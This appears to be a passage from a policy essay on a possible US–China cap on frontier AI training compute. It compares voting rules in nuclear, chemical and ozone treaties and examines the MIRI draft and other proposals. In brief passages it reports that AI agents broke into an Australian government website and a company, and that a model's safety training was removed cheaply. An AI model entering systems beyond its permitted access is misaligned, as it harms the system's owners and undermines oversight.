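Kratsios also doubts that such a body would do the job well. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express. Oweke, who helped create the UN's AI bodies, agrees that the companies know far more than the governments and international bodies trying to supervise them. A badly informed regulator could set a limit too low and prevent medical or scientific advances, or set it too high and falsely reassure people.

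The most serious part of the case against a joint limit concerns security. AsiaOne reported that Bessent sees the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. If both countries signed a cap and only the United States kept to it, China would have the most capable models and the United States would have given up its best means of responding. This argument may even get stronger as frontier models become more dangerous, because falling behind would then do more harm.

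The policy also has a commercial side. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", which he defined as owning and using the best technology for one's own people. He invited other countries to build with American components, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A cap would presumably reduce the sales the government hopes to make.

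Critics answer the sovereignty argument by pointing to harm that crosses borders. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* lists a pandemic from a biological weapon that someone abroad designs with AI, a cyberthreat that copies and adapts itself, and a war between the United States and China over the AI race. In a milder example, Australia's prime minister said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website and reached non-public files. Australia can pass its own laws, but it cannot easily supervise OpenAI's training runs in the United States. The incident also weakens Kratsios's claim that American developers are moving safely.

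When Kratsios made a similar speech in 2025, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, replied that regulation would stay with sovereign states and that the UN would only provide places to cooperate. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes him as denying any "top-down power grabs". This fairly describes the UN's present work on AI, but it offers no support for a binding cap, which would restrict what a state could allow.

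The sovereignty argument seems weaker against a treaty than against an order from the Security Council, which the United States could veto anyway. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. An American president would have to negotiate a compute treaty and two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, so elected representatives would still decide. The United States accepted limits on its nuclear tests and warships in this way.

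These replies don't refute the security argument, which depends on whether the United States could detect Chinese cheating early enough to respond. The tools for that are immature. The administration seems open to mutual restraint in a narrow case. Bessent defended the understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions by saying that it had nothing to do with competition. A cap on training would directly affect competition, so the administration would probably want much better evidence of compliance.

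### What would have to change

A government would first have to propose a cap. France and Britain want more international regulation, and China has supported a central role for the UN, but none of them proposed a compute threshold to the Security Council in September. Any member state may bring a resolution to the General Assembly, as Oweke told Stokel-Walker, and the United States and China have both done so on AI. A government would therefore not need to wait for a crisis or for the UN's planned review of its AI bodies.

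The US government would also have to change its position. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But Congress cannot make a president negotiate a treaty, and Trump has about two years left in office. Guo Shan, a research economist, told CNA that the defeat had left Trump with less room to deliver on his promises to China. If so, the new Congress could make an agreement less likely even if Trump came to want one.

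Negotiators would then have to talk about chips. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks that discussing American chip exports in separate meetings may improve the atmosphere for the AI dialogue. He may well be right about an early exchange of views on risk, but negotiators could not separate a compute limit from chip exports, because the limit is a rule about who may use how many chips and for what.

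The subject of a joint limit has become harder to raise. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China would probably see a cap on top of these controls as another way to keep it behind. It might be more interested if the United States relaxed the controls in return, but the United States has less to offer if China needs fewer American chips. Bessent says that the H200, which he calls Nvidia's second-tier chip, is still the most advanced that China can buy, and that China has ordered few of them while it tries to develop its own.

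Both countries would need domestic rules before they could exchange reliable information. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel requires each government to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two governments to agree on which ones to pass on. A cap would need the same arrangement for training runs, which companies have more reason to hide. Incident reporting could still be good practice. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that sharing information about incidents is where international action might be achievable.

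A bad enough accident might speed up agreement on a joint limit. But when autonomous agents broke into a company and a government website in 2026, the two leading AI powers responded by agreeing only to set up a channel for warnings.

Trump and Xi's next chance to discuss a joint limit is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). A cap is unlikely to come up. The American hosts have cut the G20's sixteen working groups to four tracks and focused the agenda on deregulation, energy and technological innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The two presidents also have tariffs to discuss, as their trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027.

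Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Miliband has promised to make AI central to it. He could add a compute threshold to the agenda, but G20 leaders adopt their joint declarations by consensus, so the United States could keep the threshold out of the final text.

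## How do existing treaties decide what to restrict?

In most treaties that restrict dangerous technology, all the member governments agree on the restriction, usually by consensus or by ratifying a text, and a smaller council then applies it by majority vote. Changing the restriction later is normally much harder than applying it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is an exception, because two thirds of its members can tighten a limit for everyone, including those who voted no. A compute limit would probably need a similar rule, since its threshold would go out of date quickly.

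### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear weapons to all but five of its parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the others, under an agreement with each state, to check that they do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons, but it does not decide who may have those weapons.

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the agency's decisions. Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board chooses the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has no country among the ten, the Board also chooses the leading country from that region. The full membership elects another 22 by region. The main nuclear powers therefore always have seats, but each has one vote and none has a veto.

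The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and the budget by two thirds. When inspectors find a breach, the Board must tell the state to correct it and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials. The full membership can suspend a persistent offender by a two-thirds vote. Stronger measures are up to the Security Council.

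The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025. According to France 24's *UN nuclear watchdog declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties*, nineteen members voted for the finding, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, eleven abstained and two did not vote. According to a BBC report in the Saudi Gazette, the Board also declared that Iran's conduct raised questions for the Security Council, but it put off deciding when to send its formal report. Russia and China could not block the finding, but either could veto new sanctions in the Security Council. A compute agency with the same rules could find the United States or China in breach but have little power to enforce the finding.

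The Board can also use an ordinary vote to add materials to the Statute's definition of "special fissionable material", which already includes plutonium-239 and enriched uranium. A compute agency could use a similar power to decide which new chips count towards a limit. Amending the Statute is much slower. Two thirds of the members voting must approve the change, and two thirds of all members must then accept it under their own constitutions, after which it binds every member that stays in the Agency. The members approved a larger Board in 1999, but 25 years later too few had accepted the change for it to take effect.

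### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and makes the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) responsible for checking compliance. Under *Article VIII*, the members elect an Executive Council of 41 states for two-year terms. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and 16 seats normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Decisions of substance need the votes of two thirds of all Council members, or 28, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In practice, the Council has generally worked by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*.

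Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site anywhere on the other member's territory. The accused state must let the inspectors in, though it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members (31 votes) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

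A government that wants to stop a challenge inspection has to persuade 31 other Council members to vote against it within 12 hours. If inspections instead needed the Council's approval by the usual two-thirds majority, 14 members could block one by abstaining. The existing rule would be valuable in an AI treaty, because the United States or China could probably find 14 allies but would struggle to find 31. However, there is little evidence that the rule works, because no country is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention began, perhaps because governments fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

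*Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a slow route and a faster one for changing the treaty's rules. An amendment to the main text fails if any member votes against it. For technical changes, such as adding a substance to the lists of chemicals, the Convention's Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of its approval. This process takes about a year. If a member objects, the full membership decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote.

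The members first used the faster route after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018. According to the Government of Canada, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to the list on 16 October that year. Russia also made its own proposal. CBW Events (2019) reported that Russia and Burundi each objected to one of the Council's two decisions in April 2019. The members' conference in The Hague adopted both proposals that November. China Daily quoted the head of the OPCW as saying that members had never updated the list before. The changes took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal. That delay is long for AI, but under the rule for amendments Russia could have blocked the Western proposal.

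### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under *Article 2* of the Protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members can "adjust" the limits on chemicals already covered. They must receive a proposal six months before they meet and must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every member, normally six months after formal notice of the decision.

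The original rule, in the 1987 text published by UNEP, favoured the biggest users by requiring the two thirds to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. A 1990 amendment, also published by UNEP, replaced this test with the two separate majorities. Rich countries or developing countries can still block an adjustment as a group, but no single state can. A compute treaty with the 1987 rule would give the United States a veto, because it has well over half of the world's AI computing capacity.

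Adjustments take effect quickly by treaty standards. Members adopted one set on 7 December 1995, and it bound all of them from 5 August 1996, according to the University of Oregon's treaty records. They have continued to use the procedure, including at a meeting in Quito that the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) describes. They can also use it to correct the "ozone-depleting potentials", the weights used to compare chemicals. An AI treaty would need similar weights to compare chips, or arithmetic at different levels of precision.

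To restrict a new chemical, members of the Montreal Protocol need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1997 they adopted both an amendment and adjustments to existing limits. According to the University of Oregon's records, the adjustments took effect after six months, while the amendment needed 20 ratifications and did not take effect until November 1999. A compute treaty with these rules could lower its threshold quickly but might need years to add something new, such as a limit on research.

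The 1987 text also made tighter limits the default for the main group of chemicals. Members had to cut consumption to 80 percent of the 1986 level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. The second cut would take effect unless two thirds of the members, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have in practice adopted its adjustments by consensus. It is hard to know how much the option of a two-thirds vote contributed to this. A government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise, but the Protocol also had advantages that a compute limit lacks. Manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals, and developing countries received extra time and money to switch.

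### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Exporters can also restrict a technology without a treaty. Seven nuclear exporters began meeting in London in 1975, after India had used a Canadian-supplied reactor and American heavy water to make plutonium for its first nuclear test. Their group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 member governments. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes its two lists, one of specialised nuclear goods, such as reactor parts, and one of dual-use goods, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers. Experts discuss changes to the lists during the year, the governments agree on them by consensus at an annual meeting, and each government then puts them into its own law.

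The group has no legal power over its members and does not vote on individual sales. Each government licenses its own exporters, and nobody checks whether governments apply the lists correctly. But when one government refuses a dual-use sale, the others are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. This makes it harder for the buyer to find another supplier.

Countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group have to meet its conditions when they buy, but have no vote on them. Some developing countries have long complained that this restricts their access to nuclear technology. The group replies that most of its members are major importers and follow the same rules, and that almost all refusals concern countries with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. Reitmann adds that export controls of all kinds covered 2 percent of the European Union's exports in 2022 and stopped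 only 0.04 percent. These figures are a good answer to the claim that controls severely restrict trade, but they don't address the complaint about having no say.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule has also caused disputes among its members. In 2008, at the request of the United States, the members exempted India from the requirement that buyers accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, allowing sales to Indian civilian facilities under IAEA inspection (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). The members have since failed to agree on whether India may join. They have also argued over Russian sales to India and Chinese sales to Pakistan, which the sellers justified under exceptions that other members thought did not apply. Reitmann reports that members now share less information with governments they see as rivals.

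Few countries make the essential equipment, so a group of chip suppliers could be much smaller, which would make consensus easier. But China would be mainly a customer, so it would have little more reason to accept the group's rules than it has to accept American export controls today.

### Two test-ban treaties

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The negotiators chose states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear reactors, so that no important country could stay outside the treaty. Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify; India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Any one of these nine states can keep the treaty from entering into force,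 even though most other countries have ratified it.

The IAEA Statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. No single country could block it, and it took effect within a year of its signing. A compute treaty would have to include both the United States and China to do much good, so its rule could not be quite as flexible. But it could still avoid requiring ratification by dozens of countries that have few chips.

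The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, is the closest precedent for a limit on the size of training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union needed no council, because either could refuse any change. They had to measure the size of explosions from far away, and they accepted that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Disputes about measurement delayed the treaty's entry into force until 1990, although both governments said from 1976 that they would respect the limit.

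The table compares the decision rules. The times for the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol assume that nothing delays the procedure.

| Regime | Who votes | Majority | Who can block | How fast the rule can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 35 Board members | More than half of those voting; two thirds on the budget | No single state | One Board vote to add a material; years to amend the Statute |
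| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 Council members | Two thirds of all members; three quarters to stop a challenge inspection | 14 Council members on most decisions; any state on amendments | About a year for technical lists |
| Montreal Protocol | All members | Consensus, or two thirds with majorities of developing and other countries | More than a third of voters, or half of either group | About a year for adjustments; longer for new chemicals |
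| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 supplier governments | Consensus | Any member | Yearly meeting, then national laws |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 44 named states must ratify | All 44 | Any of the 44 | Not in force after 30 years |
| Threshold Test Ban | United States and Soviet Union (now Russia) | Both | Either | Whenever both agree |

### Civilian uses and private owners

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI chips are ordinary commercial goods, used by hospitals, banks and universities and owned mostly by private companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends the comparison, arguing that chips are in some ways easier to control. He writes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. He also estimates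 that a training run possible by 2030 would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten large companies.

Existing treaties also cover private industry, so private ownership of AI companies is not a reason to think a treaty impossible. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers commercial chemical plants, and the Montreal Protocol restricted products that companies were selling legally worldwide. In both cases governments accepted the duty and then passed laws for their own firms. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets. AI companies would want stronger protection, because a thief can copy a model, unlike a chemical plant.

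Civilian use makes AI chips harder to restrict than uranium. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring its enrichment, but they can't tell from a chip whether its owner will use it to answer customers' questions or to train a frontier model. Chips are also reusable, so a company could use a cluster legally for eleven months and break the limit in the twelfth. Controls on sales would therefore not be enough, and inspectors would have to know how owners were using their chips.

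Test bans offer a partial solution. The United States and the Soviet Union once planned to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and an explosion for digging a canal looks much like a weapons test. In 1976 they agreed on a companion treaty that applied the 150-kiloton cap on weapons tests to individual peaceful explosions too. A compute threshold could likewise apply to every training run, so that inspectors would not have to judge what a developer intended. It would also stop some harmless and useful runs.

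The comparison with nuclear material is weakest once a model exists. The IAEA can ask for nuclear material back, but nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the parameters. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A rule about large training runs would not cover such a small amount of training. Gomes also thinks that restricting access pushes users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. Having few chip manufacturers clearly does not prevent resale. Gomes notes that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

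Gomes still draws on the nuclear model. He wants an international body "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA, with safeguards built into chips. This seems reasonable, because an agency could copy the IAEA's Board and its procedure for reporting breaches without assuming that chips behave like uranium.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts different countries than a cap on frontier AI training would. It let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, while the other parties agreed not to acquire them. A training cap would fall first on the United States and China, which have the most to lose and the most power to refuse. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Montreal Protocol are better guides because the leading states accepted limits on themselves. The Montreal Protocol also let developing countries delay their main cuts by ten years.

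### The speed of change

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve, whereas a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests allowed explosions of the same power in 1990 as in 1974. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, if a treaty took a year to lower its threshold, as it would under the Montreal Protocol's procedure, developers could by then stay within the old threshold and build models that would have needed three times as much compute a year earlier. If the change took twenty months, as it did for the nerve agents, they could build models that would have needed about six times as much.

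Belfield accepts that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Algorithms have already improved a lot. In response, he expects the threshold to rise over time so that officials examine only the few largest runs, which will probably still need huge numbers of chips. This works better for supervision than for a ban, because a treaty meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability would have to keep lowering its threshold as algorithms improved, covering more developers each time.

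Consensus looks unsuitable for updating compute restrictions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added its dual-use list only in 1992, after Iraq had used such goods in a secret weapons programme, and a compute agreement might not be able to recover from a similar delay. Ratifying every change would be even slower. The quickest existing method is a vote by a standing body, such as the IAEA Board, which has the power to add materials. Governments could also write a schedule of lower thresholds into the treaty and require a large majority to stop each step, as the Montreal Protocol did with its second cut.

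Either method would require major concessions from the United States and China. A compute council that could lower the threshold would have far more power over their economies than the IAEA's Board, which decides which materials to count but not how many reactors a country may build. The two countries might insist on a veto, which would bring back the risk of deadlock. A schedule would at least let them see the future limits before signing, although nobody can say now how fast algorithms will improve.

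## Who would decide and authorise training runs under the proposed agreements?

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would run the agreement together, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run above the approval threshold, wherever it took place. Other members would accept the same duties without a vote. Three other proposals would leave the decision to national governments, to AI safety institutes, or to whoever licensed the chips.

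### The Council and the technical body

Article III of the draft creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, decides policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints a Director-General, who runs the Technical Body. The Technical Body's divisions track chips, check how owners use them, control research, collect information from governments and test models.

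The Council can act only by consensus. If its two members disagree, the proposal fails and the existing rules remain. Either member alone can also veto any decision of the technical body. The United States could therefore block an action by the technical body that China supported, but could not force one that China opposed.

The Director-General serves for four years and can have a second term. The Council can recall a Director-General early, but this presumably takes consensus too, so one country could not do it alone. That gives the post a little independence, though one country could still veto the Director-General's decisions and later refuse a second term. Article III has no fallback if the two countries cannot agree on a candidate.

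Scher and colleagues write that the Council emulates the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections. The two bodies would do similar work, but the nuclear board gives no member a veto. The Council's voting rules are much closer to those of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which let either side block changes. But that treaty bound only the two countries that controlled it, whereas the Council would make rules for every country that joined.

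This version of the agreement dates from November 2025, and Scher and colleagues republished the paper in July 2026 in the IASEAI conference proceedings. An earlier draft treaty, which accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has different institutions, so criticism of one may not apply to the other.

### A training run in France

Suppose France has joined the agreement, and a French company wants to train a general-purpose model from scratch with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is half the prohibition threshold and fifty times the approval threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about six times as much compute. With 1,000 H100s working at half their top speed, the run would last about twelve days. The company would already have to keep a cluster of that size in a facility known to the technical body.

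The French government, rather than the company, must report the run to the technical body before training starts. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body's staff can read the code and data at the data centre or through a secure system. Scher and colleagues expect some of the data to be sensitive, such as health records, trade secrets or classified material, so the draft requires a log of who has looked at it and protection against copying. If the staff do not get enough access, the technical body can refuse the run.

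Developers often adjust a training run partway through, for example when a model stops improving. The technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance, and developers would have to report each one they made.

Inspectors representing the United States and China then go to the data centre. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing before it can begin, and either side can demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on a list of permitted methods, which the technical body maintains so that better algorithms don't weaken the compute limit. An unlisted technique would also be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

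If the French developers had invented a cheaper way to train, they could not use it unless it was added to the list. Article IV has no procedure for a company to apply for an addition, and either Council member could veto it.

Once training starts, the technical body can monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. It can also test the finished model, partly to check whether the agreement's limits still make sense. A surprisingly capable French model, for example, might lead to a lower threshold for the next model.

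The company would get approval more easily if its model had a narrow purpose. The Director-General can make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and a run that qualified could start with a presumption of approval. Here too, either Council member has a veto.

France has no vote at any step. Its government files the report and could presumably forbid the run under French law, but cannot authorise it. France could still influence the agreement in lesser ways. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft from May 2026, representatives of each member would staff the division that controls research. The Council can also invite other members of its choice to join its debates and see sensitive information.

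### Refusals, leaks and pauses

Article IV does not limit the inspectors' reasons for refusing a run, and the inspectors have no deadline and no duty to explain themselves. An American inspector could refuse the French run to protect an American company's sales and cite safety as the reason. France could then use the draft's dispute procedure, which would give the United States five days to respond. If the response did not satisfy France, it could ask the Council for help, but the United States could block any ruling there.

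French developers would also worry about leaks, since their main competitors are American and Chinese. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the governments of the United States and China so that each can check compliance for itself. But under Article XIII, governments will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. These rules conflict when the technical body holds a checkpoint, because a checkpoint is a copy of the model. The ban on inspectors taking data or storage devices out of the building would help, but negotiators would still have to decide which rule prevails.

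The Council's two members would have to accept the same procedure at home. A Chinese inspector could refuse a large run in Texas, and an American inspector could refuse one in Hangzhou. Governments as well as companies would have to report their runs, so inspectors would presumably visit military data centres too. Kratsios would surely object to a Chinese official having this power. In return, the United States would get a veto over every large declared run in China, which it can't get through export controls.

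The power to pause a run is weaker than the power to refuse one. Either country can block a run before it starts. Once training has begun, a pause requires an order from the technical body, which any Council member can veto. The United States could therefore cancel a pause on an American run, even though the run could not have started without China's approval. Article IV does not say whether an inspector can withdraw approval later. This is a serious gap, because the best evidence about a model's behaviour may appear only during training. Negotiators could close it by keeping a pause in force until both countries agreed to lift it.

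### Inspections that a suspect can block

The draft allows challenge inspections to look for secret data centres, which inspectors at declared sites cannot find. Any member can request an inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activity, and the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection on their own territory. France cannot block one in France, though it has a say in who the inspectors are.

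Scher and colleagues model this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention and quote its right to request an inspection, but they omit the voting rule that makes that right effective. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. Under the MIRI draft, any Council member can block an inspection by objecting, even if that member is the suspect.

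The Convention's rule would not work in a council of two, because if the United States accused China, excluding both of them would leave nobody to vote. It might be better to let each Council member order a fixed number of inspections on the other's territory without asking permission. The draft already caps inspections at 20 a year in each country, so it would be fairly easy to give each member the right to order some of them.

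The threat of detection is not very credible if the most important suspects can veto an inspection. Both countries would keep using their own intelligence services, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but other governments would learn less from a refusal than from an inspection. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections "a critical function" because a government that sees no credible threat of detection may fear that its rivals will cheat.

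### Amendments without a vote

Under Article XIV, any member can recommend an amendment through the Director-General. The Council must consider the recommendation but does not have to adopt it. When the Council proposes its own amendment, it sends the text and its reasons to all members. The amendment takes effect as soon as the United States and China agree, without a vote or ratification by anyone else.

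France would therefore be giving two other governments the power to rewrite its obligations. Members of the treaties described earlier give up much less. Even the Montreal Protocol, which can bind a country to a decision it voted against, gives that country a vote. Article XIV also does not require approval by any legislature, including the US Senate, so an American president might be able to change US commitments by agreement with the Chinese government.

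All members can attend a review conference every three years, but the article gives the conference no power to change the text. A member that strongly objects to an amendment can leave with twelve months' notice. It must first give up or disable its large clusters, so leaving would not allow the French company's training run to go ahead.

The consensus rule would probably protect the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it, as Scher and colleagues argue, but it would also make the agreement hard to strengthen. If better algorithms made the limits too loose, a Council member whose companies benefited could block tighter ones. The Director-General could impose an emergency change, but it would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval.

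### The case for a council of two

Scher and colleagues have several reasons for making the Council so small. The United States and China lead the world in AI, so an agreement without either would fail, and together they could probably persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. The two hold an estimated 90 percent or so of the world's AI computing capacity, which supports the first claim. Whether they could bring in nearly every other country depends on how much other governments would give up to stay on good terms with both.

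They also want an agreement that can change quickly, which is easier when few governments have to consent. This is a strong argument, because a fixed threshold would soon go out of date. However, two governments can deadlock, with no third vote to break the tie. The United States and China have been slow to settle even the details of their channel for AI incidents, and changing a limit on training would be much harder.

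Another reason is mistrust. The draft gives the technical body only the tasks that need a central office, such as maintaining the limits, and supports separate checks by the United States and China, so neither has to rely on international staff to tell it that the other is complying. This seems sensible for those two rivals, but most other countries have far weaker intelligence services and would have to accept what the two told them.

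Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the Council's first two members, but concede that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other large economies will sign only if the agreement suits their interests. MIRI's guide is more cautious, describing a Council made up "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. Admitting another member would change the governance structure, which requires an amendment, so both countries would have to agree. Each new member would presumably receive a veto, which gives the first two a reason to keep others out.

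MIRI expects governments to adopt the agreement in stages. In its plan, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking their own chips. They then share information about their most important systems and notify each other before major training runs. They negotiate verifiable limits only after that, and other countries join once an agreement exists. This order is fairly realistic, because it would let both governments practise reporting runs before either could refuse one. It would also mean that countries such as France joined after the United States and China had settled the rules.

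### A treaty without a council

An older proposal would leave the decision to France. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a full draft treaty under which each government would ban civilian and military AI systems above a fixed compute cap and regulate its own developers in a band below it. The French run would fall in that band, so the company would have to satisfy only the French authorities, with evidence such as risk assessments, security measures and outside audits.

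If a training run was likely to cross the compute cap, the government of the country where it took place would have to stop it. The only evidence needed would be the amount of compute. Each government would need a tested plan for stopping such runs before they crossed the cap or immediately afterwards. Governments would also report anyone they suspected of developing highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where France, unlike most countries, has a veto.

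Miotti's proposed treaty leaves many of its procedures and institutions to be settled later. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, but the treaty has no voting rule for the meeting. They would also negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would enforce the treaty and take over adjusting the cap. The treaty would take effect once any two countries had ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. This would make it easy to bring into force, but it would depend on governments stopping their own companies from exceeding the cap, and a government that wanted to win an AI race would have little reason to do that.

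### A pause that depends on tests

Scholefield and colleagues would base the decision on what a model can do. In their conditional treaty, AI safety institutes choose a compute threshold. The institutes or other public bodies must audit any model above it during development, examining the model's inner workings as well as its answers. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member governments must ensure that its development pauses. The rule would ideally cover military models too.

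It is unclear which institute's finding would count, and the proposal has no procedure for settling disagreements between institutes. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run the most revealing tests only on models developed in their own countries, because the tests require secret information. In that case, the French institute would examine the French model, and the others would have to accept its result. This would suit France much better than the MIRI draft, but American and Chinese institutes would also be judging their own countries' most valuable companies. China had no official institute when the paper appeared in 2025, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

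The tests are also immature. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and changing the wording of a question can significantly alter the results. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's concern that a model that passes a test for a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. A model might answer biology questions very well and still not help an amateur build a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to a model could make a biological weapon.

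Many results would probably be inconclusive, and the proposal implies two different rules for those cases. The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that a developer must stop if the institutes have doubts. But governments have to impose a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that the developer could continue. A treaty would need to specify one of these rules, and the choice might matter more than the threshold.

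### A pause built into the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" triggered by compute alone. The chips themselves could stop a training run that reached the compute threshold. Tests would help experts update the threshold, for example when a new model matched an older one with less compute, but a bad test result would not stop a run.

Their most practical version is offline licensing, in which a chip may perform a limited number of operations before its owner needs a new licence. Suppose each of the French company's 1,000 chips had a licence for 10²⁰ FLOP. At half speed, the licences would run out after a little over two days, with a fifth of the training done. The licensing authority would then decide whether the run could continue. It might renew licences automatically in normal times but refuse in an emergency, or if someone had moved the chips to a forbidden country.

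Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that manufacturers could introduce these licences within a year by updating the software built into existing chips, but people might forge the licences. A more secure system would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitored the chip and automatically stopped a run at the limit. This system would take several years of research. A developer might also split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit, so inspectors would still have to examine the whole project.

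The paper leaves open who would issue the licences. It suggests a national regulator or a treaty body, and a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN for export rules. These choices would have very different results. A French regulator could approve the French run alone, while a council under the G7 would include France and exclude China.

The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | Who can stop a run | On what evidence | Who can overrule them |
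|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | American or Chinese inspectors before it starts; the technical body afterwards | Code, data and planned compute; later, the model's behaviour | Nobody before it starts; either Council member can veto a pause |
| Miotti | The government of the country where it takes place | Compute above the cap | No treaty body |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Governments, after a finding by AI safety institutes | Tests and other evidence about the model | Not settled |
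| Al Ramiah and colleagues | The chip, or whoever licenses it | Compute used | Depends on who issues the licences |

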